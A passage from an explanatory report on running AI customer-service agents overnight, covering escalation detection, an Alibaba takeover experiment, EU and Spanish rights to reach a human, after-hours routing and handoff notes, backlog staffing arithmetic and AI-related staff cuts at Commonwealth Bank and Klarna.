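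Precision also depends on the share of conversations that need a person, so a vendor's figure may not apply to a quiet night. About a third of the conversations that Hernandez Caralt and colleagues studied were frustrated. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 17% of the others but still had 74% precision. If the 20 cases on this night were the frustrated ones, the same error rates would produce 19 correct flags and about 65 false alarms, for a precision of 23%. Adding two examples to the prompt made GPT-4o flag fewer conversations, and with that version the night would produce 13 correct flags, 11 false alarms and 7 missed cases. To reach 90% precision when only one conversation in twenty needs a person, a detector can wrongly flag no more than about one in 190 of the rest.

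When triggers are combined, their false alarms add up. If five triggers together catch 19 of the 20 conversations that need a person, but each also wrongly flags two that no other trigger flags, only 19 of the 29 flagged conversations need a person, a precision of 66%.

### What happened when people took over at Alibaba

The fullest evidence on what follows an escalation comes from an experiment at Alibaba, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 workers to supervise an AI agent, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. Only 5.8% of the workers' 680,676 chats were standardised enough to be eligible for AI. Supervisors still handled the rest of their chats themselves.

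The monitoring software consisted of two algorithms. One checked the customer's words for frustration or doubts about the service, and the other checked for requests the agent could not handle.

In the randomised comparison, AI-eligible chats were about 15% shorter when people supervised the agent, and customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The main daily analysis found no clear change in the share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days, but an hourly analysis found a rise of 2.5 percentage points. Ratings for the supervisors' other chats rose by 0.09 points, probably because the agent had freed some of the supervisors' attention. Across all chats, neither ratings nor repeat contact changed significantly.

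Wang and colleagues then sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by how they were escalated and compared each with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone.

| Escalation | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, by algorithm | 4,879 (44.1%) | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional, by algorithm | 954 (8.6%) | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
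| Started by the worker | 1,362 (12.3%) | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| None | 3,874 (35.0%) | −48% | No clear change | −0.858 |

(The durations are ordinary percentages. Wang and colleagues give logarithmic estimates, so their text has 40.8% for emotional escalations and 64.6% for chats without one.)

When a worker took over because the agent had reached the limit of its abilities, the customer lost some time but was otherwise served as well as if a person had handled the whole chat. When a worker took over because the algorithm had detected frustration, customers still rated the service almost a full point lower and were more likely to come back with the same problem. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative got better results than those brought in by the frustration alert, although their chats included both technical and emotional trouble.

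Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to timing. The frustration algorithm tended to trigger escalation late in a chat, after several useless exchanges, while technical escalations and those started by workers came much earlier. Workers who took over late also made less effort. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 after the other kinds of escalation, replied slightly more slowly, asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions, but they showed as much empathy as in other chats. The proposed explanation is learned helplessness, in which a worker who joins a conversation that already looks lost sees little point in trying.

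The experiment doesn't prove that explanation, though it is plausible. Alibaba randomised workers but not the timing of takeovers, so late takeovers coincided with angry customers, and either could have discouraged the workers. To compare types of escalation, Wang and colleagues matched chats by the kind of problem, the customer's and worker's histories, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message. But a chat entered the emotional group because its customer later became frustrated, and the customer in the matched chat may have been more patient from the start. Some of the 0.928-point drop may therefore reflect differences in customers' patience rather than what the agent or worker did. The estimate for emotional escalations also uses only 446 rated chats, counting both sides of the comparison.

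### When the takeover comes hours later

Supervisors were present throughout the experiment and the average chat lasted under eight minutes, so a person took over within minutes, while the customer was still there. During unstaffed hours, a takeover may not come until the next morning, and the experiment didn't test how customers or employees would respond to that delay. An angry customer might have calmed down by then or bought the product elsewhere. An employee who reads the case fresh at 9 a.m., without other chats open, might try harder than Alibaba's workers did, or might see the case as even more hopeless. The good result for technical escalations doesn't apply to overnight delays either, because it depended on someone finishing the job straight away.

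The chats without an escalation are also a poor guide to how an agent would perform alone. Supervisors and algorithms had already removed the 65% that seemed to be going wrong, so the 0.858-point drop was measured on the agent's easiest conversations. Without takeovers, the average result would probably have been worse, although a current agent would need less help than this 2024 one.

The finding about timing is probably the most useful one for overnight service, even though it comes from staffed hours. If a frustration trigger fires only after the customer is angry, an angry customer then has to wait until morning. A request for a person, a topic outside the agent's remit or a first failed attempt usually comes earlier, when the agent can still stop trying, record the problem and tell a fairly patient customer when a person will reply.

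## Checking when the law entitles people to a human

A company can usually decide how readily its agent escalates. But where customers have a legal right to a person, the company must honor a request for one, whatever escalation thresholds it has set. These rights differ in who holds them, at what stage of a purchase or complaint they apply, and whether they apply outside business hours. Lawmakers seldom address unstaffed hours directly, so finding out whether a right applies then often means reading several provisions together.

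### Buying financial services in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) covers financial services that consumers buy at a distance, such as bank accounts, loans and insurance. A directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws, and the laws for this one had to apply from 19 June 2026.

The directive adds Article 16d to an older law on consumer rights. In the final text from the Council of the EU (2023), the article gives consumers who use a trader's online tools the right "to request and to obtain human intervention" before they conclude a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The employee who steps in must speak the language in which the consumer received the contract information, and the trader has to prove that it complied.

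The limit to business hours appears only in recital 40, not in Article 16d itself. Recitals are numbered paragraphs that come before a law's articles and explain their purpose. Recital 40 describes human intervention as free and available "during business hours of the trader". It also says that requests made after the contract is concluded should not burden the trader unduly, and gives renewals and major difficulties for the consumer as examples of when they might be justified.

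EU courts use recitals to interpret articles, but a recital cannot take away a right that an article grants. A consumer could therefore argue that the right applies all night. The trader could reply that obtaining a person's help doesn't have to mean getting it immediately, and that the recital shows what the legislators intended. The trader's argument seems stronger, so a bank probably doesn't need night staff to comply. But the directive does not define business hours, and a bank that opens accounts through its app at 2 a.m. is arguably doing business then.

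If a firm delays a customer's conversation with a person until morning, it may have to delay the contract too. Suppose a customer opening a savings account at 2 a.m. asks for a person to explain the penalty for early withdrawal. If the agent books a callback for 9 a.m. but lets the customer sign at 2:10, the customer enters the contract without the help that the directive entitles them to beforehand. It would be safer to save the application and let the customer finish it after the callback. Consumers can withdraw from most of these contracts within 14 days, but that right doesn't replace the conversation.

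Many products fall outside Article 16d. Where another EU law has its own rules on explaining a product to consumers, only those rules apply. Recital 20 gives the laws on mortgages, investments and insurance distribution as examples. Consumer loans have their own new directive, which applies from 20 November 2026 according to *Distance Marketing of Financial Services Directive (EU) 2023/2673*, a page by Malta's consumer authority (MCCAA). *Digital Fairness Act Series*, a law firm's overview on Inside Privacy, lists consumer credit among the areas where people dealing with a chatbot can already insist on human intervention. A bank whose agent sells several products therefore has to check the rules for each one, because a customer can move from a savings account to a loan in one chat.

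### Ireland, Germany and France

The directive generally forbids member states from adding to or weakening the rules it harmonises, so national versions should be similar. But lawyers describe them differently in ways that matter outside business hours.

Ireland's finance minister signed the country's regulations on 30 June 2026, eleven days after they should have applied, according to *Ireland’s new distance financial services rules*, a briefing by the law firm Matheson. The right to a human covers the period before the contract and, in justified cases, the period after it. Failing to comply is an offence, and the consumer protection authority or the central bank can prosecute the trader. Neither Matheson's briefing nor *Click, Cancel, Comply*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, mentions a limit to business hours. Ireland used two of the five choices that the directive left to member states,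 but both concern the right to withdraw from a contract.

The Irish briefings also leave it unclear whether an AI agent that answers an ordinary phone call counts as an online tool. Matheson ties the right to the trader's online interface, which is close to the directive's wording, while Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) describes the right as covering purchases online or over the phone. A deployer would therefore do well to offer a person both online and by phone.

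In Germany, the duty applies where a provider relies exclusively on chatbots or other automated tools, according to PayTechLaw's *Remote Selling Law 2026*. A bank that uses an agent only at night, when its advisers are off duty, might argue that it doesn't rely exclusively on the agent. A customer who contacts the bank at 2 a.m. could reply that no human was available. France introduced its rules by order and decree in January 2026, to apply from the same June date, according to Service Public's *Sale of financial services* (2026).

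### Spain's three-minute rule

Spain has gone much further with its new customer service law, BOE's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025), which sets minimum standards for every channel. The preamble gives companies six months to adapt, but the binding text gives them twelve, so the deadline is 28 December 2026.

The law covers providers of water, gas, electricity, passenger transport, post, telecoms and financial services, whatever their size. It also covers any other company that sells mainly to consumers in Spain if the company or its group has at least 250 workers, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. The company can be based anywhere, and it remains covered if a contractor runs its customer service from another country. The law would cover a large online retailer but not the small shop with the broken coffee machine.

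Customers have a right to a human once they have bought something, signed a contract or received a personalised offer, but not while they are only browsing. The EU directive protects them most before they sign a contract, while the Spanish law mostly helps them afterwards, when something has gone wrong. Neither gives job candidates this right. Their protection comes mainly from rules on automated hiring decisions.

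Article 8 forbids companies from using answering machines or similar systems as the only form of customer service. A chatbot must let the customer ask for a person at any point in the conversation. The law defines that person as a human operator who gives their identity at the outset and replies in real time, so a callback the next morning doesn't qualify.

Some of the escalation settings described earlier would break this rule, such as a counter that waits for a customer to ask twice. An instruction not to hand over password resets would also break it if the agent applies it to customers who ask for a person. The agent can still offer to solve the problem itself, but it can't require customers to accept that offer before transferring them.

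The company must also connect 95% of customers who ask for a person to one in under three minutes "on average". This wording mixes a percentage with an average, but the natural reading is that at least 95 requests in 100 must reach a person within three minutes. A customer who is unhappy with the operator can ask for a supervisor. If none is free within three minutes, the company may call back on the same working day. The article does not offer this option for the first request, which suggests that its drafters did not want a callback to be enough.

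### Why Spain's rule applies at night

Article 14 ties customer service hours to trading hours, which for an online business are the hours when customers can make purchases. A large web shop that takes orders at 2 a.m. must therefore have customer service at 2 a.m., and Article 8 contains no exemption for the night. Together, the two articles appear to require any covered company that sells around the clock to have a person available at all hours, although an AI agent may answer first.

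A regulator or court could take a milder view. Article 9 lets companies adapt their staffing to changes in demand, and a company might cite it to defend having few staff at night, though it would be harder to use it to defend having none.

On-call staff would rarely be enough, since few people can wake up, log in and read a case within three minutes. A contractor in another time zone could respond in time if its operators speak the right languages. In a region with a second official language, such as Catalonia, customers can ask for service in that language if the company operates there.

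The three-minute figure alone doesn't show whether a company has anyone on duty at night, because the law requires companies to assess their service every year and an annual average can hide the lack of night staff. A company that gets 1,000 requests a day to speak to a person, 40 of them overnight, could leave all 40 until morning and still report that it answered 96% within three minutes, even though it would be breaking the rule on hours. If 30% of requests came outside office hours, the low end of CallSphere's range for calls to small businesses, and the company left them all until it reopened, it could report 70% at best. An auditor should ask for the night figures separately.

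### Services that need cover 24 hours a day

Companies that provide a basic service continuously must offer customer service 24 hours a day, every day of the year, for reports of interruptions. This clearly covers electricity, gas and water. A single flight or coach journey probably doesn't count, because the law defines a continuous service as one that the provider supplies over time or in repeated instalments. Electricity, gas and phone retailers are exempt while they have less than 5% of the national market and stay below the size limits for other companies.

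When a customer reports an interruption, the company must reply within two hours with whatever it knows about the cause and when service should return. An agent connected to the network's fault records could give that answer by itself, probably faster than a call centre during a storm. But the ban on offering only automated service has no exception for interruptions, so a caller who asks for a person is still entitled to one. This matters for someone who depends on an electric breathing machine and needs more than an estimated repair time.

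Telecoms companies follow their own sector's law first, and Law 10/2025 applies to whatever the sector law does not address. The exemption for small phone retailers suggests that legislators expected larger ones to provide round-the-clock cover.

Law 10/2025 sets different rules for finance by amending an older law on the financial system. A bank or insurer must run its complaints service during commercial hours. It needs 24-hour cover only where necessary for complaints about neglected faults in services that must run continuously. The text doesn't list those services, though card payments are a plausible example. The financial rules also forbid automated systems as the only channel on the phone or online, but they replace the three-minute standard for phone calls with a duty to answer as soon as the company's staff and equipment allow. A Spanish bank may therefore have more freedom at night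 than a large Spanish clothes shop, even though a customer locked out of a bank account may need help more urgently than one waiting for a clothes order.

### Telling customers that they are talking to a machine

A customer who doesn't know they are talking to a machine may not think to ask for a person. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI systems, at the latest when the conversation begins, unless this is already obvious.

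The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI falls on the provider of the system, which is usually the vendor. A company that commissions an agent and runs it under its own name can also have this duty, so a deployer shouldn't assume that the vendor has taken care of it. The duty applies at every hour and in every sector, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a human. An agent could comply fully by introducing itself as an AI assistant and then refusing every request for a person. During unstaffed hours, the opening message should therefore also tell customers when a person will next be available.

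Several US states have disclosure rules too. A 2025 Maine law bars businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they give clear notice. In Utah, a business generally has to tell customers whether they are dealing with AI if they clearly ask.

### Proposals for a wider right

EU consumers have no right covering all sectors to reach a person when a company uses a chatbot. The European Commission's review of consumer law found this gap, according to LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025). The Commission may try to close it through the Digital Fairness Act, a planned law on how companies treat consumers online. Its work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Companies have no duties under the act yet, because the European Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a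 text after the proposal, which usually takes more than a year.

In every sector, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally lets people ask for a human to intervene when a company makes a decision about them entirely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. This could help a customer whom an agent has refused credit, but not one who would simply prefer to talk to a person. The GDPR does not require the intervention to happen outside business hours.

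The United States has no general right to deal with a person either. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would make companies tell customers when they are dealing with AI and, on request, transfer them to a person in the United States. The bill specifies the location because its main purpose is to keep call centre jobs in the country. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Since January 2026, California has required food delivery platforms to provide a way to reach a person when their automated service can't resolve a problem.

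### Should there be a person at any hour?

Supporters of the right to a human mostly argue that it is fairer to people who find automated services difficult. According to the preamble to Spain's law, many municipalities have no bank branch, and older people, poorer people and residents of small towns tend to have weaker digital skills. The preamble also argues that better customer service would keep disputes away from consumer authorities and courts. Ireland's finance minister, Simon Harris, defended the right by saying that people who buy online deserve the same protection as people who buy in person (Law Society of Ireland's *Stronger protection comes in for financial-product purchases*). *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for human intervention whenever an AI-based decision may significantly affect a consumer.

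Harris's comparison better supports a right to reach a human during the day than at night, when bank branches are closed too. The case for night staffing depends more on what people lose by waiting. It is strong for a household without heating but weak for a customer disputing a delivery charge.

The main objection is cost, and legislators partly accepted it. The EU directive's recital limits the right to business hours and mentions undue burden, while Spain does not require small energy and phone retailers to provide round-the-clock cover.

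A rough calculation shows that the cost per request is much higher for a company that gets few requests. Suppose 20 customers ask for a person at random times during a twelve-hour night, and each conversation takes ten minutes on average. With one employee on duty, about 22% of the customers would wait longer than three minutes because the employee would be talking to someone else. With two employees, only about 2% would. If each employee costs €20 an hour, two cost €480 a night, or €24 per request, and each is idle about 86% of the time. A company with only two requests a night could meet the standard with one employee, but would pay €120 per request.

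Ten companies of that size could share a contractor's two operators and bring the cost back to €24 each. The Spanish law permits this, but the operators would have to know all ten companies' policies, and without access to each company's accounts they could do little more than the agent had already done.

A strict right may also lead companies to offer less at night. Because Spain ties customer service hours to the hours when people can buy, an online shop can avoid the duty by closing its checkout at midnight. Customers who prefer to shop late would then lose the service, though the experiment by Fang and colleagues suggests that an agent alone is better than no service. Most large retailers would probably rather pay for a contractor than give up a third of their trading hours, but a company close to the size limit might not.

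The case for a right to reach a person at any hour is therefore strongest for service interruptions and other problems that get worse overnight. Spain follows this principle for utilities, but for large online shops it bases the right on the hours when customers can buy, which are a poor guide to how urgently they need help.

The table shows the legal position in early December 2026. The Spanish entries reflect the most natural reading of the law, which courts have not yet tested.

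| Jurisdiction | Sector | Who can ask for a person, and when | Hours | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Financial services sold at a distance, unless another EU law has its own rules | Consumers, before the contract and in justified cases afterwards | Business hours, according to a recital; the article sets no limit | Applies since 19 June 2026 |
| Ireland | The same | The same | No limit mentioned by Matheson or McCann FitzGerald | In force since summer 2026 |
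| Germany | The same, where the provider relies only on automated tools | The same | No limit mentioned by PayTechLaw | Applies since 19 June 2026 |
| Spain | Large companies selling to consumers | Customers, at any point in a conversation | Whenever customers can buy | Companies must adapt by 28 December 2026 |
| Spain | Electricity, gas and water | Customers, at any point in a conversation | 24 hours for interruptions, with an exemption for small energy retailers; trading hours for the rest | Companies must adapt by 28 December 2026 |
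| Spain | Telecoms | Customers, under the sector's own law first | Probably 24 hours for interruptions, except at small phone retailers | Companies must adapt by 28 December 2026 |
| Spain | Banking and insurance | Customers with a complaint | Commercial hours; 24 hours for some complaints about continuous services | Companies must adapt by 28 December 2026 |
| EU | All sectors | People subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects | None specified | In force (GDPR) |
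| EU | All sectors | Nobody; people must only be told that they are dealing with AI | Every hour | Applies since 2 August 2026 (AI Act) |
| United States | Call centres | Customers, on request | No duty yet | Bill before Congress |

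## Passing on a case when nobody is there to take it

Spain will soon require large online shops to have a person available at 2 a.m., but most companies can still choose how to handle a case their agent escalates at night. The customer with the broken £180 coffee machine has sent a photograph, and the refund is above the agent's authority limit. The shop could leave a ticket for the morning, book a callback, contact an on-call employee, pay an outside answering service to speak to the customer, or pass the case to colleagues where it is daytime.

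### Five routes and what they cost

Prices vary widely between countries and suppliers, so the table uses invented ones. It is based on 20 escalated cases a night, 12 minutes of work on each and a wage of €20 an hour. The on-call employee gets €60 for each night on standby and an hour's pay for each call-out.

| Route | Cost per case | Cases it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket for the morning | €4 | Refunds and billing errors that an employee can settle from the record | The customer may be unavailable when the employee has a question |
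| Booked callback | €4, plus repeat calls if nobody answers | Matters that need a conversation, such as a locked account | A late call breaks a promise |
| On-call employee | €80 with one call-out a night, €620 with one every ten nights | Rare cases that cannot wait | Few people can do this often |
| Outside answering service | Its fee, plus €4 | Callers who want to speak to someone but can wait for a solution | Operators often cannot open accounts |
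| Team in another time zone | €12 for a dedicated employee, nearer €4 if the team has other work | Many cases a night, or a legal duty to answer live | The team needs the right languages, access and authority |

A ticket is enough for the coffee machine, because the employee already has the photograph and only has to approve the payment. A customer locked out of an account probably needs a callback, because the employee has to ask questions to confirm the customer's identity.

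On-call cover costs less per night than a night shift but far more per case. Using it for ordinary escalations would also be unbearable for the person on call, because 20 cases in twelve hours would mean an alert every 36 minutes on average. Most companies should keep it for emergencies.

An answering service usually only takes a message, so the company pays its fee as well as the €4 for the work still to be done in the morning. The fee can be worth paying if many callers hang up on a machine. A team abroad can finish the case overnight, but only if the company lets it approve a £180 refund.

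### Checking whether anyone is there

Before the agent offers a live transfer, software should check that someone can take it. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, describes how a company builds this check into its agent's conversations:

1. An administrator creates a rule with a time zone and opening hours for each day of the week. Teams in different regions can have different rules.
2. When a customer asks for a person, the conversation reaches an "availability block", which compares the current time with the rule.
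3. If the office is open, the agent sends a message and starts the transfer.
4. If the office is closed, the agent explains the opening hours or offers other ways to follow up.

The same block can instead check whether anyone in a particular team is available. A company should use both checks, because each can be wrong on its own. A rule based on days of the week would treat Christmas Day 2026, a Friday, as an ordinary working day unless someone changed the rule. An availability check might list an employee as available after they had gone home without logging out.

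Google's contact centre platform works in a similar way. According to Google Cloud's *After hour deflection for calls and chats*, administrators set opening hours, which can differ by queue, channel and language, and then choose what customers get outside those hours. In a mobile app, the choices include a scheduled call during opening hours, an email address, another phone number and voicemail. Callers can go to a queue with longer hours, another number or voicemail, or hear a recorded message before the call ends. Chat customers can get an email address or links to other pages.

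A scheduled call helps the customer more than an email address does, because it gives them a set time instead of leaving them to start again. Google's mobile version can fill in details such as the app version and device type, but the customer probably still has to describe the problem again.

Google has separate settings for a closed office and a busy one. A company needs both, because an office that is open at 7:45 p.m. can be too busy to answer before it closes at 8.

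### Transfers and promises that fail

Google's platform has an optional setting that lets employees transfer customers to closed queues, so a customer can end up in a queue with nobody there. The setting can be sensible, since some closed queues still have employees logged in and others have an AI agent that works around the clock. But if the receiving queue has an after-hours message, a chat customer gets it after the transfer. Someone who has spent ten minutes explaining a problem could then learn that the office is closed, or have to explain it again to another AI agent.

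An AI agent that transfers conversations without checking whether anyone is available can leave every customer who needs a person that night waiting. A time limit shortens the wait. If nobody accepts the transfer within, say, two minutes, the agent should take the conversation back, tell the customer that nobody answered and offer a ticket or callback. Zendesk lets companies write a separate reply for failed escalations and vary it by opening hours.

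Agents can also promise help from staff when nobody is working, especially if their instructions come from support scripts written for a staffed office. An agent following such a script might say "Someone will be with you shortly" at 2 a.m. Ordinary code can take the next opening time from the opening-hours rule and insert it into the message, so the model doesn't have to guess.

A ticket that nobody owns is harder to notice, because the customer has a reference number and the agent's record shows a completed handoff. This can happen with Google's voicemail option, where the platform alerts the employees assigned to the queue the customer called. If the company has set up voicemail on a top-level queue with nobody assigned to it, the recording is available in the customer records system, but there is no assigned employee to alert. A ticket addressed to "Support" can also end up without an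 owner if each employee assumes that a colleague will take it. The deployer can prevent this by naming an owner for each night's cases in advance and sending any case that nobody has opened by 9 a.m. to a team leader.

### What to tell the employee and the customer

The employee who opens the case in the morning needs five pieces of information. For the coffee machine, they might look like this:

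| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | A refund of £180 for a machine that arrived broken; the customer doesn't want a replacement |
| Actions taken | The agent confirmed the order and delivery date and received a photograph; it has not paid anything |
| Promises made | An employee will email by 10 a.m. |
| Reason for escalation | The refund is above the £100 limit |
| Deadline | 10 a.m. today |

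The employee who takes over a case needs to know what the agent has done and promised, or they may pay a refund twice or break a promise. They also need the reason for escalation, because it affects what they should do first, such as deciding on a refund above the limit or calling a customer who asked three times for a person. The case also needs a deadline, which should be the earliest of the time promised, any legal limit and the point at which waiting would make the problem worse.

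A full transcript contains most of this, but an employee with ten cases to read may miss the one line that matters. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard way to record work that people and AI agents share. One of its invented examples is a 3 a.m. handover note about three tickets, from an Asia-Pacific support team to a European one. One ticket is waiting for the customer, another is with the legal team, and the third has an AI-written reply that nobody should approve as it stands, because it quotes an outdated shipping policy. That warning is probably the most valuable part of the note, because the draft itself might look fine.

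Under CHAP, a handoff starts as a proposal, and the recipient takes over the work by accepting it. This makes it possible to see when a case has no owner. But both teams in the example are at work. When the office is empty, nobody can accept a case until morning, which is another reason to name an owner before the night begins.

The customer needs less detail, but it has to be accurate. For the coffee machine, the agent could write: "Nobody can approve this refund until we open at 8 a.m. An employee will email you by 10 a.m. Please keep the machine until then." The message should also include a reference number and instructions in case the problem becomes urgent. The agent shouldn't imply that the refund has been approved, because the customer might spend the money on a new machine.

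### Questions with a default answer

When an agent needs only one small decision from a person, CHAP lets it send an employee a whisper, which is a question with a fixed set of answers, a deadline and a default. If nobody replies by the deadline, the agent uses the default and continues.

In one of Shahid and colleagues' examples, a company's internal question-answering agent doesn't know whether adoptive parents get the same leave as biological parents. It asks the human resources team to choose "yes, the same", "no, different" or "needs case-by-case", which is the default. An employee answers in thirty seconds, and the agent adds the answer to its knowledge base so it doesn't have to ask again.

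This design works well during staffed hours, when most questions get an answer and an employee can quickly correct a bad default. During unstaffed hours, nobody answers, so the default decides every case. Suppose the default is wrong for one question in five, and employees answer 95% of questions before the deadline during the day. If the employees are always right, only 1% of daytime questions end with a wrong answer. At night, the same agent with the same default gets 20% wrong.

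The danger depends on what the default does. A default of "needs case-by-case" leaves the matter open, so it is fairly safe at any hour. In another of Shahid and colleagues' examples, a customer has two active orders and mentions cancelling only one. A default of "cancel the older order" might be tolerable at 2 p.m., when an employee can restore the order before the warehouse packs the other one, but at 2 a.m. the wrong parcel could be on a lorry before anyone reads the record.

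A deployer should therefore choose night defaults separately, weighing the harm from a mistake against the harm from delay, as for any other action. At night, the agent should hold most requests by default, with exceptions such as a stolen bank card. It should check the human team's opening hours before asking them. Otherwise the customer waits ten minutes for an answer that cannot come, and the record lists a consultation with a human team, which a hurried auditor might mistake for human review.

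CHAP is still a draft. Brightbeam AI developed it, and Shahid and colleagues work there. They list testing in real workplaces as future work, and there is no evidence yet on how often employees answer whispers in time, day or night.

### Does the morning team understand the case?

Even a complete handoff can fail if the recipient misreads it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026), a November paper from Australia's national science agency, argues that delivering records doesn't show that anyone has understood them. It recommends testing a handover before relying on it, by having the receiving team explain what the work covers, apply what it has learned, find the expertise it needs and identify the questions that remain open.

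Zhu and colleagues looked at how three commercial products pass conversations to employees. Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and relevant data, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. All three help the employee continue the conversation, but the product documentation doesn't describe any test of whether the employee has understood it.

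The paper is a design proposal and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show that such tests would reduce errors. It also acknowledges that they take time, and that someone can repeat the main points correctly without understanding everything. Still, the argument is stronger for overnight cases than for live ones. An employee who takes over during a chat can ask the customer what a confusing message meant, but one who reads the case at 8 a.m. may have only the text. If that text is an AI-written summary, it may leave out the confusing part.

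A full test would be excessive for routine cases such as a broken coffee machine. Before acting on a case that involves an account change or a large sum, the employee could write one sentence stating what the customer wants and what the company has promised. A colleague or a program could then compare it with the transcript. If this took a minute per case, checking all 20 of the night's cases would add ten minutes to the morning for a team of two.

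### Twenty cases by morning

On the night with 400 conversations, the agent's detector flagged 20. Suppose these cases arrive evenly between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m., one every 36 minutes. Two employees start at 8 a.m., take the oldest cases first and spend 12 minutes on each. Together they finish ten cases an hour, so they clear the backlog at 10 a.m.

A case waits an average of 6 hours 54 minutes before someone starts on it. Six hours of that pass before the office opens at 8 a.m., because the average case arrives at 2 a.m. The other 54 minutes pass after the office opens, and a third employee can shorten only that part of the wait.

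| Staffing | Backlog clears | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Two employees from 8 a.m. | 10:00 | 6 h 54 min |
| Three employees from 8 a.m. | 9:24 | 6 h 34 min |
| Two employees, one starting at 6 a.m. | 9:00 | 5 h 39 min |
| Two employees from 8 a.m. and one from 8 to 11 p.m. | 9:36 | 3 h 52 min |

The third morning employee shortens the average customer's wait by only 20 minutes. Moving one employee's start to 6 a.m. shortens it by an hour and a quarter without adding working hours, though the company loses two hours of cover later in the day. The evening shift reduces the average wait the most. It handles just five cases, but those customers would otherwise have waited longest, and they now get a person at once. The evening employee is busy for only one hour in three and could spend the rest checking the agent's other conversations. More customers probably write at 9 p.m. than at 4 a.m.,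 which would make the evening shift even more useful.

These figures assume the morning team does nothing else. If new customers take up half its time, the two employees won't clear the backlog until noon, and the average wait rises to 7 hours 48 minutes. The list also leaves out the two customers the detector missed.

Weekends are much worse. If the office closes at 8 p.m. on Friday and cases keep arriving at the same rate, 100 are waiting at 8 a.m. on Monday. Two employees on eight-hour shifts can finish 80 of them on Monday. The other 20 are the ones that arrived on Sunday night, so an agent that told these customers to expect a reply "tomorrow morning" will have misled them all. Three employees would clear the backlog by 2:48 p.m., so a third employee is well worth having after a weekend, despite making little difference on a Tuesday.

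The agent can avoid such false promises by counting the cases already waiting. On an ordinary weekday, two employees start only ten cases before 9 a.m., so the agent can promise a start by then to the first ten customers but not to the other ten. It also needs to count booked callbacks, because a calendar that offers 9 a.m. to everyone will soon have more appointments at that time than employees to take them.

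### When companies cut the staff behind the agent

An agent that resolves more conversations leaves fewer for employees, and many companies have cut staff in response. If they cut too many, escalated cases wait longer. With one employee instead of two, the backlog of 20 cases would clear at noon. After a weekend, one employee who did nothing else would not catch up until Thursday afternoon.

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, misjudged this in 2025. In July it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because of a new AI voice agent on its customer enquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the agent had reduced the number of calls, but the union's members said calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took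 the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, according to the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*.

In August 2025 the bank reversed the 45 cuts and apologised. It told HRD, in *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, that its assessment had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. Employees could keep their jobs, move to another role or leave. The bank didn't say in its statement whether calls had risen, so that claim comes mainly from the union.

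The reversal did not last as a general policy. By July 2026 the bank had cut hundreds of workers from its chat support, many of them contractors at a call centre outside Johannesburg run by the South African company Nutun. The Bloomberg report *Thousands of customer service workers face the axe as AI takes over* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) puts the savings at tens of millions of dollars a year, citing a person familiar with the work. The bank said it had added more than 140 jobs at Australian call centres over the previous six months. According to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*, the union said in July that the bank planned to cut 176 technology and engineering jobs.

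The agent had also become more capable, or at least took on more of the work. Brunskill reports in *CBA replaced hundreds of offshore roles with AI; Bloomberg* that about 85% of the bank's self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 were resolved without leaving the messaging channel. That figure comes from the bank, and it leaves about 15% unresolved there. The bank's platform handles more than two million voice and message conversations a month, according to Information Age, so even a small error in forecasting how many will go unresolved could leave many customers waiting. None of these reports gives separate figures for the night.

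Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the other well-known example. In February 2024 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people again. In *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 employees"), a Polish trade article from August, Chum (2026) draws the lesson that complicated cases need experts. The headline seems to present the company's estimate of the assistant's workload as a count of dismissals. Klarna kept the assistant when it returned to hiring, and by late 2025 it estimated that the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents.

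Other companies have cut staff without a public reversal. According to the same Los Angeles Times report, Brink's Home Security, a US alarm company, used AI to reduce its calls by about two thirds and cut its call centre workforce from about 800 to 400, mostly by moving people to other divisions or not replacing those who left. Calls fell more than staff numbers, so each remaining employee has about a third fewer calls and more time for each one. The company may well need that time if the AI has taken the easy calls.

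## Handling emergencies and people in distress at night

On the example night, the average escalated case waits almost seven hours for an employee. A refund can wait that long, but a few messages are about emergencies that can get much worse within minutes, such as a gas leak or a threat of suicide. The agent can rarely resolve these cases itself. It should direct the customer to someone who can, usually an emergency service that works all night, and take any protective step within its authority limit.

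| Report | What to do at once | Whom to alert | What not to attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
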